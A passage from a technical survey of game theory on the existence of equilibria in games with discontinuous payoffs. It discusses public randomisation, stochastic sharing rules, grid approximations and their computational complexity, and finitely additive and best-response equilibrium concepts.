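Harris identifies three classes of games that don't need the signal. If only one player moves at a time and there are no chance moves, the earlier theorem applies. If each player has finitely many actions, distinct actions can't merge in a limit. In a two-player zero-sum game, all the equilibria of a subgame give the same payoffs, so choosing between them at random doesn't change the payoffs.

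It is less clear whether public signals belong in a theory of players who act independently. Harris acknowledges that they are added from outside, but replies that players already have to coordinate on one of several equilibria, and a signal only lets them coordinate on one chosen at random. His extended definition also includes every limit of equilibria from suitable finite approximations and every limit of approximate equilibria.

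Myerson and Reny object that a correlation device can add equilibria that are far from any approximate equilibrium of the original game. For example, in the earlier game where two players want to choose numbers on the same side of 1/2 but prefer different sides, a public coin toss would let each get 1.5 on average, which they can't both get close to by randomising independently. The objection is a good reason not to add signals to every game, but it has less force in the four-player game, where the coin toss reproduces the limit of what players can do without one.

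Myerson and Reny (2020), in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games*, avoid adding a device by defining a solution as a limit of the outcome probabilities in approximate equilibria. They don't require any single strategy profile to generate the limiting probabilities.

### When chance supplies the signal

A signal can also vanish when players move one at a time, if the game includes a chance event. Luttmer and Mariotti (2003), in a comment also titled *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Continuous Games with Almost Perfect Information*, give a game with five stages. As He and Sun describe it, player 1 chooses a₁ from 0 to 1, and player 2 then chooses a₂ from 0 to 1. Next, chance draws a number x uniformly between −(2 − a₁ − a₂) and 2 − a₁ − a₂. Player 3 then chooses U or D, and player 4 chooses u or d. The first two players' payoffs are:

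| Later choices | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| D | a₁ | 2a₂ |
| U, then u | 2a₁ | a₂ |
| U, then d | 0 | 0 |

Given their payoffs, player 3 chooses U and player 4 chooses u if x is negative, and player 3 chooses D if x is positive. If x is 0, player 4 is indifferent. Player 3 then prefers U if player 4 chooses u more than half the time, and D if player 4 chooses u less than half the time.

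Unless a₁ and a₂ are both 1, x is equally likely to be positive or negative, so players 1 and 2 expect payoffs of 1.5a₁ and 1.5a₂, respectively. If player 1 chooses 1, player 2 can get almost 1.5 by choosing a number just below 1, and so has a best reply only if choosing exactly 1 gives at least 1.5. When both choose 1, x is certain to be 0, and the only replies by players 3 and 4 that give player 2 at least 1.5 give player 1 exactly 1. Player 1 would then do better by choosing 0.99, since player 2 would reply with 1 and player 1 would get 1.485. Any number between 0.99 and 1 would be better still, and the closer to 1 the better, so player 1 has no best choice.

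The sign of x acts as a public coin toss here, which disappears when the interval shrinks to a single point. He and Sun extend the interval by a small ε at each end, and players 3 and 4 face the same indifference for every x from −ε to ε. If players 1 and 2 both choose 1, the later players can still use the sign of x to choose between the two outcomes. Players 1 and 2 then get 1.5 each, and this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium for every positive ε.

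He and Sun generalise this into an existence theorem without an added signal. For games with simultaneous moves, they assume that every stage also includes a chance event whose distribution has no atoms, whatever has happened before, though they can relax this in the first stage. When players move one at a time, only the chance events already in the game need to be atomless, and an equilibrium exists in which nobody randomises. Luttmer and Mariotti's game violates the condition only at the pair of choices a₁ = a₂ = 1, but that is enough to leave the game without an equilibrium.

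The condition works because players can divide the possible values of an atomless chance event in any proportion. To produce a payoff halfway between those of two later equilibria, they play one for half of the values and the other for the rest. A public random number is the special case in which the chance event affects nothing else. Barelli and Duggan (2021), in *Subgame-perfect equilibrium in games with almost perfect information*, prove that if a game's own chance events are atomless, public randomisation adds no new equilibrium payoffs.

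### Sharing rules that depend on chance

Simon and Zame's tie-breaking rule selects a payoff vector for each action profile. The *stochastic sharing rules* used by He and Sun can also depend on a chance event, or state. In the version of Luttmer and Mariotti's game with a wider interval, one such rule gives players 1 and 2 the payoffs 2a₁ and a₂ if the state x is negative, and a₁ and 2a₂ otherwise. Players 3 and 4 are willing to carry out this rule because they are indifferent for x from −ε to ε.

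He and Sun prove that a suitable rule exists even if the possible payoffs change abruptly with the state, as long as they satisfy Simon and Zame's conditions in the players' actions. The distinction makes sense because players optimise over their actions but don't choose the state. In one of their applications, firms see a random demand shock in each period and then choose their output, and the price can also depend on past output. Prices and costs must vary continuously with output, but they can jump at particular values of the shock.

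Sharing rules in these games also avoid an objection to Simon and Zame's original theorem. Stinchcombe's example showed that a rule can support a strictly dominated action by replacing payoffs that were already specified. Wei He and Yeneng Sun point out that this can't happen in their setting, because the payoffs at the end of the game are fixed. The rule only chooses among payoffs from equilibria of the remaining game.

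## Fine grids and finitely additive strategies

A common reply to these existence problems is that real prices and bids have a smallest unit. If bids must be in whole cents, up to some limit, each bidder has finitely many possible bids. If there are also finitely many types, Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed-strategy equilibrium under any tie-breaking rule.

The equilibria are often the ones we would expect. In Lebrun's auction, if a coin toss breaks ties and bids are in whole cents, bidder 1 bids 0, and bidder 2 bids 0.01 if the prize is worth more than 0.02 to them and 0 otherwise. In the auction between Alice and Bob where Alice wins ties, she can bid 1 and Bob 1.01. *Non-Price Equilibria in Markets of Discrete Goods* points out that any minimum bid increment restores a pure equilibrium in this auction.

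If actions really do come in a smallest unit, people are playing the grid game itself, and it has an equilibrium. But when players choose a time, a location or a division of forces, the modeller has to choose the grid, and that choice can affect the equilibrium. Suppose shop 1 in the pricing game sets prices in whole cents and shop 2 in multiples of five cents. In one equilibrium, shop 1 charges 0.04 and shop 2 charges 0.05. Shop 1 always makes the sale, because shop 2 can undercut it only by charging nothing.

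This advantage shrinks as the grid steps get smaller, but not in the Sion–Wolfe game. There, the value is 2/5 on a shared grid and 1/3 if player 2 can get closer to 1/2, however fine the grids are. A grid can also leave out an action that matters. In Stinchcombe's example, leaving out 0 leads both players to the wrong end of the interval.

Khan and colleagues conclude that a game on a continuum is incomplete until the modeller specifies which large finite sets the continuum represents. They cite Jackson for the opposite view, that equilibria on fine grids are misleading when the continuous game has none. Khan and colleagues' view is easier to accept for prices, because actual prices are in whole cents and the continuum is a simplification. For locations on a street, the "real" grid is harder to identify.

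Grids also grow quickly. A bidder who can choose among 100 bids on each of five items has ten billion combinations. Martin and Sandholm (2022) avoid grids for this reason. In *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks*, they represent mixed strategies directly by training neural networks that turn random noise into actions.

### Finding an equilibrium on a grid

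Nash's theorem proves that an equilibrium exists but doesn't give a method for finding one. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general finite game belongs to PPAD, a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. It is also PPAD-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem in the class. Nobody knows an algorithm for PPAD-complete problems whose running time grows only as a power of the problem's size.

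The difficulty of finding an equilibrium in a first-price auction depends on the tie-breaking rule and the bidders' beliefs. *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (2021) studies auctions with continuous values, finitely many possible bids, and the *uniform* tie-breaking rule, which gives every tied bidder the same chance of winning. In these auctions, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete if bidders may hold different beliefs about each other's values.

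Chen and Peng (2023), in *Complexity of Equilibria in First-Price Auctions under General Tie-Breaking Rules*, assume that bidders share the same beliefs and have independent values. Under the uniform rule, they give an algorithm that finds an ε-equilibrium for n bidders in time proportional to n⁴, for any fixed ε. The problem is PPAD-complete if the auctioneer can set the odds separately for every pair and trio of tied bidders, even with only three possible bids. The two results don't quite prove that the uniform rule is easier, because the hardness result requires ε to shrink as the number of bidders grows.

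Chen and Peng's proof shows why the odds for trios matter. To encode a hard problem, one bidder's behaviour must affect another's without an equal effect in return. This is hard to do with odds for pairs, because if Ann wins 70% of her ties with Ben, he must win the other 30%. Chen and Peng add a third bidder, who bids 0 half the time and makes the highest bid otherwise. In a three-way tie, Ann's and Ben's chances don't have to add up to 1, because the third bidder can also win.

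When values are discrete too, there may be no pure equilibrium. Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions*, prove that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete if bidders' beliefs may differ, and that finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete. *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* shows that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is still NP-hard when bidders share their beliefs but their values are correlated, and the proof does not rely on an unusual tie-breaking rule. The paper also gives fast approximation algorithms for symmetric auctions and for a fixed number of bidders.

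In October 2026, *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* showed that finding a mixed equilibrium in such an auction is PPAD-complete under the uniform rule, even with a fixed error and only three possible bids. The proof combines many small auctions into a large one by giving a value of 0 to everyone outside a chosen group of at most four bidders. The outsiders still bid 0, so if everyone in the group also bids 0, the uniform rule gives the outsiders a share of the prize. The proof therefore raises the group's values and bids so that its members rarely bid 0. The paper describes the complexity as wide open for the most standard case, in which values are independent and beliefs are shared.

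### A strategy "just below 1"

Finitely additive strategies keep the continuum of actions but change what counts as a mixed strategy. In the earlier example, a person names a number from 0 to 1 and receives that amount, except that naming 1 pays nothing. A finitely additive strategy can give probability 1 to the numbers from 1 − ε up to but not including 1, for every ε above 0. Each number then has probability zero, because a short enough interval excludes it. The payoff is at least 1 − ε with probability 1 for every ε, so the expected payoff is 1, which no ordinary strategy achieves.

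This strategy cannot be countably additive. The intervals [0, 1/2), [1/2, 3/4), [3/4, 7/8) and so on each have probability zero, but together they contain every number below 1. Countable additivity would make their total probability zero too.

Khan and colleagues require a strategy to give every set a probability. The description "just below 1" leaves some of these probabilities open, such as the probability that the number is rational, and there are many ways to fill them in.

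They also use a stricter notion of convergence than weak convergence, which requires the probability of every set to converge. As the grid gets finer, the person's best choice moves from 0.99 to 0.999 and onwards towards 1. Under weak convergence, the limit is choosing 1 for certain, which gives a payoff of zero. But the probability of choosing exactly 1 is zero on every grid, so under the stricter notion it must also be zero in the limit. The sequence has no single limit under this notion, because the probability of a set containing every second choice keeps alternating between 0 and 1. Some generalised subsequences do converge, and each of their limits puts all its probability just below 1.

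In the location game, shop 1 can now locate just below the border at 0.8 and shop 2 exactly on it. They get 0.8 and 0.2, with ties still split equally. In the invented game where player 1's two atoms merge at 1/2, player 1 can now stay just to either side of 1/2 and receive the full payoff of 1.

A limit of grid equilibria can also preserve how the players' choices compare. Suppose each of two players chooses the highest number below 1/2 on their own grid. In the limit, both choices are just below 1/2, but their joint distribution still gives probability 1 to one of three outcomes, depending on the grids: player 1 is closer to 1/2, player 2 is closer, or they tie. An ordinary limit puts both players at exactly 1/2 in all three cases.

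### Three theorems

Khan and colleagues published three theorems in July 2026 about games with bounded payoffs. The games can have any non-empty action sets and any number of players, even infinitely many.

- *Existence.* Every such game has an equilibrium in finitely additive strategies, in which no player can gain by switching to any single action.
- *Stability.* Suppose the payoffs of a series of games approach those of a final game, and the largest difference at any action profile shrinks to zero. If equilibria of these games converge, their limit is an equilibrium of the final game.
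- *Finite approximation.* Some equilibria are limits of equilibria of finite games that eventually include every action. This remains true if the players repeatedly discard weakly dominated actions in each finite game. Both sets of limits are stable in the same sense.

If payoffs are continuous and action sets are compact, then for every finitely additive equilibrium there is an ordinary equilibrium with the same payoffs. If a game has ordinary ε-equilibria for every ε > 0, as Lebrun's auction does, some limits of these ε-equilibria as ε goes to 0 are finitely additive equilibria.

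The new equilibria can also give both players more than the old ones. In an example by Khan and colleagues, player 1 chooses a number x from 0 to 1 and one of two projects, while player 2 chooses a number y from 0 to 1. Project A gives each player (2 − x)(2 − y). Project B gives each player 1.5(1 + x)(1 + y) if both numbers are below 1, and nothing otherwise. In the only ordinary equilibrium, player 1 chooses project A, both numbers are 0 and each player gets 4. In a new equilibrium, player 1 chooses project B, both numbers are just below 1 and each player gets 6. Ordinary strategies can come close to this. If player 1 chooses project B and both numbers are 0.99, each player gets 5.94 and could gain at most 0.03 by deviating.

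The stability theorem covers only changes that are small at every action profile. If player 2's head start in the Sion–Wolfe game falls from 0.5 to 0.499, some payoffs change by 2, because the points where payoffs jump move. The theorem therefore doesn't cover slight changes in the head start, and such changes do make the game's value jump.

If players discard dominated actions in the finite-approximation theorem, the limits give probability zero to each such action, but not always to the whole set of them, contrary to what Khan and colleagues state. In a 1945 game by Abraham Wald, two players each name a whole number, and the player with the lower number pays 1 to the other. Every number is weakly dominated by the next one up, so the set of dominated actions contains every number and must have probability 1. *There Ain't No Such Thing as a Free Equilibrium* (2026) proves more generally that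 no equilibrium concept that always has a solution can always exclude an infinite set of dominated actions.

### Why compactness gives an equilibrium

For finitely many players, the existence proof needs only Nash's theorem and compactness.

1. We can write a finitely additive probability as a list of numbers from 0 to 1, one for each set of action profiles. By a theorem of Tychonoff, the space of all such lists is compact. The rule that the probabilities of two disjoint sets add up involves only three entries in the list, so it survives in a limit. The finitely additive probabilities therefore form a compact space too. Countable additivity involves infinitely many entries at once and can fail in a limit.
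2. For each finite set F of actions and each ε above 0, collect the ε-equilibria of all finite games that include F, together with their limits.
3. Any finitely many of these collections have a member in common. To find one, take a finite game that includes all the actions in question. By Nash's theorem it has an exact equilibrium, which belongs to every one of the collections.
4. In a compact space, closed sets with this property all share at least one point. Call it μ.
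5. Take any deviation b. Since μ belongs to every collection, there are finite games that include b and have ε-equilibria as close to μ as we like, with ε as small as we like. In those equilibria, switching to b gains at most ε, so in μ it gains nothing.

The last step works even if payoffs are discontinuous, because when the probability of every set converges, so does the expected value of every bounded function.

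### When the order of averaging matters

With ordinary strategies, averaging over player 1's actions first gives the same expected payoff as averaging over player 2's first. This is Fubini's theorem, and it fails for finitely additive strategies.

Suppose both players in Wald's game use strategies that give each number probability zero. If we fix player 1's number, player 2's is higher with probability 1, so player 1 gets −1, and averaging over player 1's numbers still gives −1. But if we fix player 2's number first, player 1's is higher with probability 1, and player 1 gets 1.

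Khan and colleagues avoid choosing an order by making the joint distribution of the players' choices part of the equilibrium. In Wald's game, player 1's equilibrium payoff can then be anything from −1 to 1. Equilibria from finite games give −1, 0 or 1, depending on whose highest available number is greater. A zero-sum game can therefore have several values. Khan and colleagues accept this and argue that game theorists were wrong to expect only one value.

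They also consider only deviations to single actions, which is enough for ordinary strategies. In Wald's game, a player who always loses can't gain by naming any particular number, but might want to switch to a strategy that always names a higher number than the rival's. Khan and colleagues reply that such a deviation has no definite payoff until we specify the limit that produces it. This reply is reasonable if the continuum stands for a large finite game, since a player with a lower maximum can't outbid the other, but it is less convincing if the players really can name any number.

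Nobody can carry out these strategies literally, because no random device draws a number just below 1. *All Games Have Equilibria in Finitely Additive Strategies* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that these strategies in effect add new points to the set of actions, and that some readers may object. It suggests thinking of these points as part of the model all along. For a price or a bid, the simplest way to interpret such a point is as the last step below 1 on a very fine grid.

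### Milchtaich's best-response equilibrium

Milchtaich (2020), in *Best-Response Equilibrium*, instead treats a mixed strategy as an outsider's description of what a player might do, which the player need not be able to carry out. His definition of equilibrium requires each of a player's actions to have a well-defined expected payoff against the others' strategies. For every ε > 0, the player's own strategy must also give probability zero to the set of actions that pay less than the supremum by more than ε.

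The definition gives sensible answers in simple cases. Suppose a buyer offers a price for an item worth 1 to the buyer and nothing to the seller, who accepts any positive price but not 0. No ordinary number is a best offer, but under this definition the buyer can offer just above 0.

The definition gives a more troubling result in the pricing game, where it counts both shops charging just below 1 as an equilibrium. For any price p below 1, the rival's price is higher with probability 1, so a shop that charges p expects to earn p. Prices just below 1 are therefore best. Milchtaich finds many such equilibria. In Hoernig's pricing game with a fixed cost of 0.16, for example, the firms can charge just below any price from 0.20, where profits are zero, to the monopoly price of 0.50.

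Khan and colleagues object to the monopoly-price equilibria. Milchtaich notes that these equilibria differ from ordinary ε-equilibria, and that the supremum is not always a player's equilibrium payoff. In the pricing game, the shops have no equilibrium payoffs, because the strategies don't determine which shop is cheaper. He argues that a player evaluates each action knowing what it is, while an outsider is uncertain about everyone's actions. This makes the definition coherent, but the prediction is still hard to believe, because if both shops charge almost 1, the one with the higher price sells nothing and could earn almost 1 by undercutting the other. If prices must be in whole cents and a coin toss breaks ties, no pure equilibrium has a price above 0.02.

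In the theory of Khan and colleagues, it is not an equilibrium for both shops to charge just below 1. Their joint income is at most 1, however the joint distribution determines which shop is cheaper. At least one shop therefore earns 1/2 or less and would gain by charging 0.90.

Best-response equilibria don't always exist either. In one of Milchtaich's examples, three players choose numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Players 1 and 2 each lose the amount they choose, so both choose just above 0. Player 3 receives player 2's number divided by player 1's, up to a maximum of 1. Averaging over player 2's number first gives player 3 a payoff of 0, but averaging over player 1's first gives 1. Because the order matters, player 3's payoff is undefined and the game has no best-response equilibrium, even though player 3's choice affects nobody's payoff. The existence theorem of Khan and colleagues does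 cover this game, because the payoffs are bounded.

In the Sion–Wolfe game, Milchtaich finds an equilibrium with a value of 1/3, the same as on grids where player 2 can get closer to 1/2. In this equilibrium, player 2 is sometimes just below 1/2 and player 1 never is, so their distances from 1/2 never have to be compared. But his definition also allows an equilibrium with a value of 3/7, in which only player 1 is ever just below 1/2.

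### Upper and lower payoffs

When strategies don't determine an expected payoff, they limit it to a range from the *lower integral* to the *upper integral*. In *Zero-sum games with charges* ("charge" is another name for a finitely additive measure), Flesch, Vermeulen and Zseleva (2017) consider two extreme attitudes to this range. A pessimistic player always evaluates it by the worst payoff, and an optimistic player by the best.

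In a 2018 working paper, Flesch, Vermeulen and Zseleva combined the two attitudes and proved that every game with bounded payoffs and any number of players has a *justifiable equilibrium*. In it, each player evaluates the current strategies by the upper integral and any deviation by the lower one. A player therefore deviates only if the worst possible result of deviating is better than the best possible result of staying. Guaranteed existence is a clear advantage over Milchtaich's best-response equilibrium. Milchtaich shows that when payoffs are bounded, every best-response equilibrium is justifiable, but some justifiable equilibria are not best-response equilibria.

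The drawback is that the players' expected payoffs may be impossible to achieve together. If both players in Wald's game choose numbers beyond any limit, each expects to win for certain, although one player's gain is the other's loss. In the pricing game, each shop can expect the full monopoly profit from the same customer. Khan and colleagues argue that this removes the conflict of interest these games are meant to describe. Their own theorem uses the same joint distribution to evaluate both keeping a strategy and deviating from it, so the payoffs in Wald's game always sum to zero.

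Milchtaich's objection uses a game in which a single player chooses a number from 0 to 1 and receives 1 if it is rational and 0 if it is irrational. If a strategy assigns probabilities only to intervals and finite combinations of them, drawing a number uniformly is a justifiable equilibrium, because those probabilities don't rule out that the number is always rational. But a number drawn uniformly in the ordinary sense is irrational with probability 1, so the player's expected payoff is 0.

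This objection depends on which sets have probabilities. If a strategy must give every set a probability, one player's expected payoff from a single choice is always well defined, and the uniform draw is no longer an equilibrium unless it gives the rational numbers probability 1. The objection about Wald's game remains, because two players' separate strategies still don't determine how likely each is to name the higher number. Even with one player, the expected payoff can be ambiguous when decisions continue forever. Vermeulen, Flesch and Zseleva look for conditions on payoffs that give every strategy an unambiguous expected payoff in this case.
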